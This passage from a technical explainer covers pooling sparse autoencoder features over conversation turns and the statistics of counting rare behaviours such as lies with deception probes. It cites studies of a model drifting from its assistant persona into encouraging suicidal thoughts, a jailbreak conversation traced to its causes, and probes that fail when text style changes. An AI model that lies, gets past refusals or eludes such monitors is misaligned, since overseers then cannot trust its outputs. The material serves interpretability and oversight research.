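If the analyst encodes each token and then averages, the insult and food features both end up at 2.5. Sarcasm ends up at 0, because another feature is stronger at each token. If the analyst averages first, the SAE keeps only sarcasm, at 4.

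Some SAEs use a fixed threshold instead, and then averaging first can only lose features. If a reading has to exceed 3, the insult reading passes at token 1, but its average of 2.5 does not. Averaging can't add a feature, because an average can't exceed 3 if neither reading does. Any new features would have to come from retraining the SAE on averages.

The decoder, which turns features back into an activation, is linear apart from a constant. Averaging the token features therefore gives a valid breakdown of the average activation, as long as the SAE reconstructs the tokens well. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* relies on this to analyze sentences. The drawback is that with 128 features active at each token, a turn of 168 tokens (about the average in Der and colleagues' data) has some 21,500 feature activations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) add, in a short account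 of the same work in *Circuits Updates*, that many SAE features are "boring" because they track syntax or particular words.

Feeding averaged activations to an ordinary SAE doesn't solve the problem. Der and colleagues measured squared reconstruction error relative to the squared size of the activation, so an SAE that output only zeros would score 1. The ordinary SAE's error was 0.162 on single tokens but 0.355 on turn averages, which are unlike anything in its training data. An SAE trained on averages had an error of 0.097 on averages and 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than outputting zeros.

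### SAEs trained on whole turns

A turn-averaged SAE has the same design as an ordinary SAE, but its input is x̄, the average of a turn's activations x₁ to xₙ. Training minimizes ‖x̄ − x̂‖², where x̂ is the reconstruction. The main objective has no penalty on total feature strength, because the encoder directly limits the number of active features to an average of 128 out of 32,768 per turn.

Der and colleagues used activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1.6 million assistant turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats. The chats predate this Qwen model, so it served as a reader model. They trained the ordinary SAE on the same turns, split into 266 million tokens.

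They compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes from a signal and keeps slow ones. Much of a token's activation encodes its position and what is likely to come next. Most of this information cancels in the average because it changes from token to token, while topic and tone remain because they tend to last through a turn.

But lasting properties are not always the important ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Token Scale* that the average also preserves steady habits of wording and formatting. And some important information is located at particular tokens. Der and colleagues cite evidence that the activation at a period summarizes the preceding sentence, but an average gives the period no more weight than any other token.

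An assistant said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9, and only features trained on averages flagged the error. One of them was labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", and its strongest examples included an answer of 99 to the same kind of puzzle. But if chatbots usually get these puzzles wrong, a feature that responds to the puzzle alone could get the same label. Testing the feature on the correct answer, 88, would help show whether it responds to the error or only to the puzzle. The error also takes up the whole one-sentence turn, so averaging doesn't dilute it.

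To keep token detail as well, the team built a nested SAE. Half of its features, the inner half, have to reconstruct the turn average by themselves, while the full set has to reconstruct each token. Training minimizes

Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + α‖x̄ − x̂ᵢₙₙₑᵣ‖²

with α set to 1. The nested SAE had an error of 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, close to the two specialized SAEs. It also had an active feature for wrong answers to puzzles.

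The team also tried separate SAEs for the average and for each token's difference from it. With the same total number of active features, this design had higher errors (0.128 and 0.212). It also makes causal analysis harder, because changing a turn-level feature shifts every token equally, so the differences and the features that describe them stay the same.

### Recognizing a turn and describing it

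Der and colleagues compared five feature lists on 2,000 held-out turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In the matching test, the judge received the labels of a turn's features and had to pick out that turn from among nine random others.

For the completeness tests, a language model first summarized each turn in 24 fields, such as topic, tone, structure and certainty. The judge then compared two lists at a time and chose the one that described the turn more fully. In a separate test, it ranked all five. The last measure used text embeddings instead of a judge to calculate how similar the labels were to the summary fields.

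| Feature list | Correct matches | Comparisons won | Average rank (1 is best) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Token features, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Token features, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

Taking the maximum works best for matching because it picks out rare, specific features, and one unusual detail can be enough to distinguish a turn from nine random ones. The summaries contain few such details because the model was instructed not to quote or paraphrase the turn. The completeness tests therefore depend more on general properties, which averaging preserves.

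The 87.9% is an average over four opponents, including the two weak nested lists. Against the token maxima alone, the turn-averaged features won 79.7% of comparisons, but this figure depends on the judging setup. In a separate check, the team wrote the start of the judge's answer, a common way to get structured output, and the win rate was 50.6%, no better than chance. With a smaller judge, Haiku 4.5, the win rate was 84.4% with this technique and 67.8% without it. The account in *Circuits Updates*, whose results are described as preliminary, gives 77%. The turn-averaged features also led in the five-way ranking and on similarity, so their advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

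Part of it may come from the labels. The labeling model received whole turns for the turn-averaged features and individually marked tokens for the token-level features, which could make the token-level labels narrower than the features themselves.

The tests also give conflicting results on how to pool token features. Der and colleagues found by inspection that maxima captured the general character of a turn "far less reliably" than sums. The maximum scored higher on their pairwise test, 67.0% to 60.2%, but the sum scored higher on the five-way ranking and the similarity measure.

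The poor results of the nested lists are also hard to interpret. About 99% of the features in the summed list came from the inner half, so the team regards the nested SAE as a turn-averaged SAE with half the capacity. But the order of encoding and pooling also differed. In these tests, the team encoded each token before pooling, even though the inner features had learned to reconstruct averages.

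A complete description can also contain errors. The team applied the SAEs to two long documents chosen from about 50, one of them a 30,000-token paper on rendering grass in computer graphics. The turn-averaged features covered computer graphics, while the summed token features did not. But both lists included deep learning, which seems out of place in such a paper. A judge looking for the more complete description has little reason to penalize an extra, wrong entry.

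### How a brief event can vanish

Averaging dilutes a short signal whether it comes before or after encoding, but averaging before encoding can reduce the signal to exactly zero. If an insult has a reading of 5 on one token of a 168-token turn and 0 elsewhere, its average reading is 0.03, which would probably be too low to be among the 128 features the SAE keeps.

Encoding the tokens first preserves the insult's full strength and position, so the analyst can then take the maximum, average over a window or read the passage. But summing the features and keeping only the top 128, as Der and colleagues did for their lists, could still drop the insult.

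Neither main test would reveal this loss. A judge can often match a turn by its subject even if the list omits the insult, and one false sentence in a long, helpful answer might change only one or two of the 24 summary fields. A more relevant test would plant short lies in ordinary turns and count how often each list contains a feature that reveals them. Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to use turn-averaged features to learn what a response is generally like, and maxima of token features to search for incidents.

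### Tracing a response through a conversation

Having fewer features helps when an analyst wants to know which parts of a conversation led to a response. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature and an edge for the estimated effect of one feature on another. With SAEs at four layers and 128 active features in each, a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens has about 128,000 token-level nodes but only about 5,000 turn-level ones. The weight of an edge between two turns is

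w = (1/n) Σₜ aₜ(d · gₜ)

where n is the number of tokens in the earlier turn, aₜ is the source feature's strength at token t and d is that feature's direction in activation space. The vector gₜ describes how the target feature's average reading would respond to a change in the activation at token t. For a turn-averaged feature, aₜ is the same at every token.

Der and colleagues used such a graph to study a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused a request, then complied and finally produced repetitive text. They traced the repetition back to a feature for jailbreak prompts, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they used token features, they traced it to chemical names and the JSON data format instead. But they built the graph by hand for a single conversation. The token SAE in this case also had no jailbreak feature, although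 another token SAE they trained on a different layer had several.

Their larger tests do not favor averaging. In 300 conversations, they changed source features directly and measured the effect on the targets. Nearly all the effects were in the predicted direction, but the turn-averaged graphs predicted their size least accurately. These graphs also explained the smallest share of the model's computation, and the nested graphs explained the largest.

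In another test, the team wrote a 12-paragraph system prompt and eight questions, each related to one of the paragraphs. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution was always 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points higher than with a neutral question, and the three kinds of SAE gave similar results.

### Shorter spans and a different target

An analyst can limit dilution by averaging over shorter spans. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on the averages of chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from ordinary text, using Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They tried three training targets:

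- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the chunk's own average, as a turn-averaged SAE does.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighboring chunk. The model processes the two chunks separately, so attention can't carry information between them.
- Joint-Chunk does both, with half of its features available for predicting the neighbor.

Averages preserve wording as well as meaning, which Cross-Chunk is meant to address. Neighboring passages often share a subject but not their exact words, so features that represent the subject are more useful for the prediction.

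The team compared these SAEs with token-level SAEs of the same size, trained on the same billion tokens. They sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about words or formatting could explain. Averaging first doubled the share of high-level features, from 17.2% in the ordinary SAE to 34.8% in Mean-Chunk, although about two-thirds of Mean-Chunk's features still failed the test.

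Having more high-level features did not always make Mean-Chunk more useful. In one experiment, the team represented 2,048 scientific papers by their SAE features. They averaged the token features for the ordinary SAE, but for Mean-Chunk they averaged the activations first and then extracted features. This is close to a direct comparison of the two orders, though each SAE was trained separately. They then measured what share of the ten papers most similar to each paper came from the same field. Averaging first made no difference here, with a share of 66.7% for the ordinary SAE and 66.6% for Mean-Chunk. Predicting a neighbor, as Cross-Chunk does, raised the share to 70.6%.

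Cross-Chunk also did best at finding another passage from the same document among 749 candidates when the two passages shared few words. It ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. Cross-Chunk was trained on a very similar task, so some advantage was likely.

### Backtracking without the word "wait"

Wang and colleagues also tested whether features recognize backtracking, where someone drops a plan after hitting an obstacle. Backtracking can occur without the word "wait", as when a person turns back from a blocked road, and the word can appear without backtracking, as on a sign for visitors. The test builds on work by Ma and colleagues on reasoning features that respond to vocabulary.

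A language model wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning. The team used 400 passages of each kind to choose one feature for that kind, and set thresholds that at most 5% of background texts exceeded. They then had the other 100 rewritten in two ways, one keeping the reasoning but not the usual cue words, and the other keeping cue words but not the reasoning. On backtracking passages without cue words, the Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% and the features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

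The gap is large, but the test was harder for the token features. The rewrites without cue words also left out words that had activated the token-level SAEs' features, and the rewrites without reasoning deliberately included such words. The team did not choose words this way for the chunk features. On the original passages, one token-level SAE detected more of the reasoning than any chunk-level SAE did.

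The team also pooled the features differently, scoring each text by its maximum over single tokens for the token-level SAEs and over chunk averages for the others. To check how much this mattered, they averaged the token features within 128-token chunks, took the maximum over chunks and reset the thresholds. The ordinary SAE's detection rate on the original backtracking passages then fell by 31 percentage points, while the share of texts with only cue words that it correctly ignored rose by 24 points. The other token-level SAE's results changed by at most five points. Its detection rate without cue words must therefore have stayed below about 10%, so pooling alone doesn't explain the gap to 66%.

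Backtracking is also a favorable example. For all five kinds of reasoning, the team scored each feature by averaging the share of cue-free passages it detected and the share of cue-only passages it correctly ignored. A feature that never activated would score 50%. The ordinary SAE scored 46.6%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%.

### Other ways to get features for longer passages

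A temporal SAE, which learns steadier features without averaging, did best of the token-level SAEs on the original reasoning passages. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) designated a fifth of the features as high-level. They added a training term that encourages those features to have more similar activations on neighboring tokens than on tokens from other texts. On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE reconstructed activations about as well as two standard designs, and its high-level features changed less abruptly from token to token.

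The less a feature varies across tokens, the less it matters whether the analyst averages before or after encoding. But a steady feature can stay active after the text it relates to has ended, as some did when Bhalla and colleagues joined several unrelated texts. An analyst who pooled only the later text could wrongly conclude that it included the earlier subject.

They also used the temporal SAE to study data in which people had chosen the less harmful of two responses. They averaged each feature over the response's tokens and compared the chosen responses with the rejected ones. Features for crime and violence were more active in the rejected responses, but so were features for quotations and transition words, so the team checked length and found that rejected responses were 29.7% longer on average. A mean already divides by length, so the difference in activity must have come from what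 longer responses contain. Repeating a comparison with the mean therefore does not fully check for length effects.

Another approach is to train a network to summarize a passage. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, encode each step of a written solution together with the steps before it. The decoder also receives the earlier steps, so the features only need to represent what the new step adds.

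For judging whether a step was correct, these step features worked better than pooled token features on grade-school math problems but worse on harder ones. Classifiers that used the step features had an accuracy of 78.6% or 80.6% on the grade-school problems, depending on the model, compared with 74.4% for pooled token features. On the harder problems, their accuracy was 82.7% or 86.2%, compared with 86.9% for pooled token features. The step features were far better at predicting a step's length, but they were trained to reproduce the step's text, which requires information about where it ends. The encoder is also a language model that the team trained further for this purpose, so its features may not describe how the original model represents a step.

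### Why persona vectors suit averaging

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that represents a character trait, such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers find one. They give the model instructions that either encourage or suppress the trait, then average the activations over the tokens of each response. The persona vector v is the difference between the averages for the two conditions. The score of a new response is x̄ · v, where x̄ is the average of its token activations. Because the score is linear, averaging the activations first gives the same result as scoring each token and then averaging. There is also no cutoff, so a brief display of the trait still affects the score, though only slightly once it is averaged with the rest of the response.

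Averaging also suits the way character appears in text. A sarcastic or flattering response usually has that tone throughout, while its words and grammar keep changing, so the average keeps the tone and removes much of the rest. Der and colleagues cite this success with persona vectors as one reason for turn-averaged SAEs.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed such averages for three models playing up to 275 roles, including consultants, jesters and ghosts. For each model, they subtracted the mean of the role averages from the average for its default assistant character. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how closely a response matches that character.

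They then projected each turn of a conversation onto this axis. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Averaging within each turn made the drift visible, whereas a single average over the whole conversation would have mixed the early turns with the late ones.

SAE features can describe a persona in more detail, but their labels are less dependable. Der and colleagues looked for features that were more active when instructions encouraged a trait than when they suppressed it. For an evil persona, both turn-averaged and token features included plausible matches, such as insults and harmful instructions. But for a persona told to invent facts, the top turn-averaged feature was labeled as declining to predict uncertain events, which is almost the opposite behavior.

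A persona score also describes the manner of a response better than the decision in it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures the two separately in experiments where a model has to share money or choose whether to cooperate. It measures manner by projecting the average activation onto the persona vector, and uses a language model to extract the decision from the text. A response can be friendly throughout and still contain a decision to betray the other player, and that decision may take up only one word and barely change the average.

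## When does a pooled score support a claim about a set of transcripts?

A pooled score can show how common a behavior is if the analyst knows how often the detector errs on transcripts like the ones being counted. For rare behavior, even a 1% false positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. In a comparison of two sets, related transcripts can also make a result look more precise than it is, and testing every feature in a large dictionary produces hundreds of differences by chance.

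### Counting a rare behavior

Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts (0.1%) contain a lie. A detector flags 95% of these transcripts (its sensitivity) and 1% of the rest (its false positive rate). It flags 95 transcripts with a lie and 999 without one, or 1.09% of the set, so only 8.7% of its flags are right. For half of its flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.1%.

Good probes have error rates like these. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), the conference version of Apollo Research's study, reports a probe that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false positive rate on unrelated chats.

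An analyst who knows both error rates can recover the true share. Let θ be that share, s the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and p the share of transcripts flagged. Flags come from lying and honest transcripts, so

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

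The numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers, which makes the result very sensitive to f. If the true false positive rate is 1%, an analyst who assumes a slightly different rate gets these estimates:

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated share of lies |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

An error in the sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 90% instead of 95% gives 0.106%.

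When f is measured on 10,000 honest transcripts, its standard error is 0.1 percentage points, as large as the share of lies. A 95% interval for the share of lies runs from 0.03% to 0.17% if it ignores the uncertainty in f, and from −0.12% to 0.32% if it includes it. Measuring f to within 0.05 points would take about 150,000 labeled honest transcripts.

The correction is more robust when the behavior is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier found security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The corrected figure was 26.5%. The classifier's errors nearly canceled, with false flags adding 4.3 percentage points and missed cases removing 4.6.

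### Error rates from the wrong transcripts

False positive rates can change with the kind of text. For instance, the mean-pooled probe tested by Al Zami and colleagues flagged 2.5% of honest answers at a threshold meant to flag 1%. If f were really 2.5% in the example above but the analyst used 1%, the estimated share of lies would be 1.7%, 17 times the true share.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. Suppose two models each lie in 0.1% of transcripts, but the detector flags 1% of one model's honest transcripts and 1.5% of the other's, perhaps because the second model writes longer responses. Using the first model's error rates for both would give estimated lying rates of 0.1% and 0.63%. The forum post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* mentions length, style and language as differences between models that make this kind of calibration hard.

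Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which using the same error rates for two models made the corrected comparison favor the wrong one with high confidence. Language-model judges had graded the models' answers to biology questions. The formula divides by s − f, which was as low as 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, so Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model before sharing error rates.

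If a detector misses most cases, a low flag rate doesn't show that the behavior is rare. Given five transcripts that each contain a lie, a detector that catches 20% of lies would miss all five about a third of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with roughly that sensitivity that reported no defects in one set of conversations. It concludes that such a result can't bound the true defect rate without human labels.

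The error rates must also use the same unit as the flags. The probe results from Zhang and colleagues can't go directly into the formula because they combine false alarms per turn with detections per transcript. The 18.9% detection rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 37 positive transcripts, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 34%.

### Labeling flagged and unflagged transcripts

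*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) estimates how many of 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports mention a pregnant person involved in the crash. Such reports are about as rare as the lies in the example. A keyword screen flagged 6,840 reports, and a classification model confirmed 5,333 of them. Rafe and Das then ran the same model on 499,306 of the unflagged reports to estimate how many the screen had missed, and people who couldn't see the model's answers labeled a sample. The corrected total was 5,467 reports, or 0.11%, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577. The interval is narrow because the model made almost no errors in the labeled sample.

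Even so, the total covers only pregnancies that officers wrote down. Judging from birth statistics, officers recorded the pregnancies of about 3% of the pregnant drivers in crashes, and they were much more likely to mention a pregnancy if the driver was injured. Counts from transcripts have a similar limit if some lies leave no evidence in the text.

In the lie example, labeling a random sample of 300 flagged transcripts would turn up about 26 lies, enough to estimate that between 6% and 12% of flags are right. A random sample of unflagged transcripts reveals much less about how many lies the detector misses. Only 5 of the 98,906 unflagged transcripts contain a lie, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. That result would still be compatible with a lie rate of 0.3% among unflagged transcripts, and at that rate the detector would be missing most lies.

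An analyst can improve on this by labeling more of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold, then weighting each label by the inverse of the transcript's chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends estimating the labeler's error rates from the same weighted sample. Labelers may err more on high-scoring items, so test cases chosen for convenience could give the wrong rates.

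### The transcript is the unit

A thousand transcripts of 500 tokens contain 500,000 token scores, but far fewer independent pieces of evidence. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for how much correlated measurements inflate the variance of an average:

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Correlation within groups multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of measurements in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 500 tokens per transcript and a ρ of 0.1, this factor is 50.9, so 500,000 token scores are worth about 9,800 independent ones. Error bars that treat every token as independent are then about seven times too narrow. A claim such as "the model lies in 2% of transcripts" is also about a share of transcripts, so the analyst should compute one result per transcript and base the error bar on how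 those results vary.

Transcripts can be related too, for example when a model responds several times to the same prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that ordinary standard errors are wrong for such groups, and so is an ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as one unit, so one set of 195 test items contained only 75 units.

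A bootstrap that keeps related transcripts together works as follows:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every transcript that belongs to each drawn prompt. In a comparison, include both models' responses.
3. Recompute the frequency or difference.
4. Repeat thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the results.

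The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way. For a corrected frequency, the error rates should also vary across repetitions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) draws a new sensitivity and false positive rate for each one.

Keeping groups together when resampling can widen intervals moderately. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) used 1,200 comparisons of research proposals from 200 groups of six. Resampling the groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons did, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. The method also needs enough groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as a common minimum. A study with 5,000 responses to only ten prompts therefore provides little evidence about prompts in general.

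### Testing 65,536 features

The dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features. If two sets of transcripts don't differ, testing every feature at p < 0.01 gives about 655 findings by chance. An analyst who got 900 would have to assume that most of them were false. Each extra pooling rule adds more chance findings, as in the Diplomacy study by Yan and colleagues.

A strict correction keeps the probability of even one false finding below 5%. The simplest version, Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value below 0.00000076. The analyst then needs about four times as many transcripts to detect a given difference as reliably as a single test at 0.05 would. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less demanding. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value, relaxes the threshold a little for each larger one in turn,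 and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of false findings on the final list. With the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the analyst keeps the longest list of top features on which chance would account for at most, say, 10% of the entries. If 400 features have p-values below 0.0006, chance would account for about 39 of them, so all 400 pass. This suits an exploratory search, where someone will examine the features further. Being on the list doesn't make a particular feature 90% certain to be a true finding.

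*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that preserve the correlations among them but have no connection to the labels. A feature passes if it predicts the label better than its copy by a large enough margin, which depends on how often copies beat the originals. On 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, 129 features passed at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

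The test covered only the 512 most active features out of 32,768, because the method needs more texts than features. That selection would tend to drop the rare features that matter most for rare behavior. The guarantee also requires copies that accurately imitate the features. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a bell-curve model, which fits poorly when a feature is zero on most texts. The paper treats the features that failed the test as noise, but some may have had an effect too weak to detect.

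With held-out confirmation, the analyst chooses a shortlist of features on one part of the data and tests it on another. A strict correction then has to cover only the shortlist, so if it has 20 features, each needs p < 0.0025. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others. Splitting the data leaves fewer transcripts for the search, and responses to the same prompt must not appear in both parts.

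None of these methods removes a bias that affects all the data. For example, differences caused by response length will remain after the corrections and appear again in the held-out transcripts.

### Shuffled labels, random networks and changes of style

A permutation baseline shows what differences an analysis would find by chance if the labels were unrelated to the pooled scores. The analyst shuffles the labels, repeats the entire procedure and compares the real result with the shuffled ones. To test all the features in a dictionary together, the analyst can record the largest difference among them after each shuffle. A real difference that exceeds 95% of those maxima passes a strict correction for testing many features, which also accounts for correlations among them. If the transcripts come in groups, the shuffling has to preserve the group structure.

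Comparing a probe with one trained on a random network shows how much of the probe's accuracy depends on what the model learned. Shuffling the labels can't show this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which an uncorrected analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. For the 2025 paper, researchers gave BERT, a language model, random weights and averaged its activations over the tokens of each of 300 movie-review sentences. Without correction for multiple tests, some components of the averages correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe had some success at predicting this. A random network still processes different words differently, so a probe on its activations can learn from vocabulary.

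Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used permutation baselines to study how four sizes of Gemma 3 represent deception. No set of directions in activation space differed significantly from the baseline. A probe limited to one direction had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, but probes with five or more directions recovered the signal. Kumar attributes these results to deception being spread over many directions, each too weak to pass the test alone. Failing to beat a permutation baseline is therefore weak evidence that a signal is absent.

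In the same study, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed in eight ways. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models, so the activations must have contained a usable signal that the original probes had not learned to isolate. Error rates measured on plainly written test cases may therefore not apply when an analyst counts lies in transcripts full of slang or role-play.

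### An order for the checks

Some of these checks have to come before others, and the later ones generally take more work.

| Check | What it can refute |
|---|---|
| Fix the pooling rule, tokens and threshold in advance | The suspicion that someone chose them to get the result |
| Repeat the analysis with other pooling rules | The claim that the finding holds however one pools |
| Calibrate the threshold by length | The claim that extra flags on long transcripts reflect behavior |
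| Match the lengths of the two sets | The claim that they differ in more than length |
| Read the highest-scoring tokens in context | The claim that the score measures what its label says |
| Have a person or judge label flagged and unflagged transcripts | The claimed frequency |
| Change the feature inside the model | The claim that it helps cause the behavior |

If the pooling rule is chosen in advance, a failed prediction is some evidence against the claim, though the rule may still be a bad one. In the experiment that compared whole responses with their last four tokens, the rule was set as part of a plan made before the final test. If another rule gives a different answer, a narrower version of the original finding may still hold. For example, a difference in maximum scores but not in mean scores can still support a claim about isolated incidents.

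To calibrate by length, the analyst sorts transcripts known to lack the behavior into length bands and sets a threshold for each band. In the earlier bell-curve example, noise alone pushed the maximum above 4 in 0.6% of 200-token texts and 27% of 10,000-token texts. Suppose two models never misbehave, but 10% of the first model's transcripts and 50% of the second's are the longer kind. A single threshold of 4 would flag 3% of the first model's transcripts and 14% of the second's. Thresholds of 3.9 for the shorter transcripts and 4.8 for the longer ones would flag about 1% for each model.

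Each band needs its own labeled transcripts. If the analyst has 1,000 negative transcripts in a band and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the true false positive rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. That range may be good enough for an alarm, but not for counting a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of transcripts. Sensitivity can also change with length, so the analyst should use the formula to correct the frequency within each band, then average the results, weighted by each band's share of transcripts.

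Calibration equalizes false alarms across transcript lengths, but the behavior still has more chances to occur in longer transcripts. Comparing transcripts of similar length addresses this. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length and analyzed each group separately, because otherwise most of a typical probe's coefficient reflected differences between the groups. But matching by length can also remove part of a real effect, for example if one model writes longer responses because it explains more.

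Reading the top tokens can quickly expose a bad label or a score that comes from quoted text, and the prompt controls described earlier also help with quoted text. But reading is a poor way to estimate how often flags are right. If 8.7% of flagged transcripts are true cases, someone who reads 20 of them has a 16% chance of finding none. A language-model judge can label many more transcripts, as in the comparisons of models' responses, but its error rates then need measuring.

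Only a claim about mechanism needs the last check. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested SAE features that were unusually active where a particular token came next. The activity test correctly rejected all 16 fake features. But when the researchers removed each real feature's contribution from the model, only 45% of the features affected predictions of their own token significantly more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity.

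In experiments by Guo and colleagues, linear probes correctly predicted in only 17% to 35% of cases whether removing a feature would raise or lower an answer's score. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in an activation, were correct in 91% to 97% of cases. The probes read only the last token, so they predicted no change for features that were active only earlier in the prompt.

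A feature that fails such a test may still matter, because other parts of a network can compensate for its removal. If the features come from a reader model, removing one changes only the reader's output.
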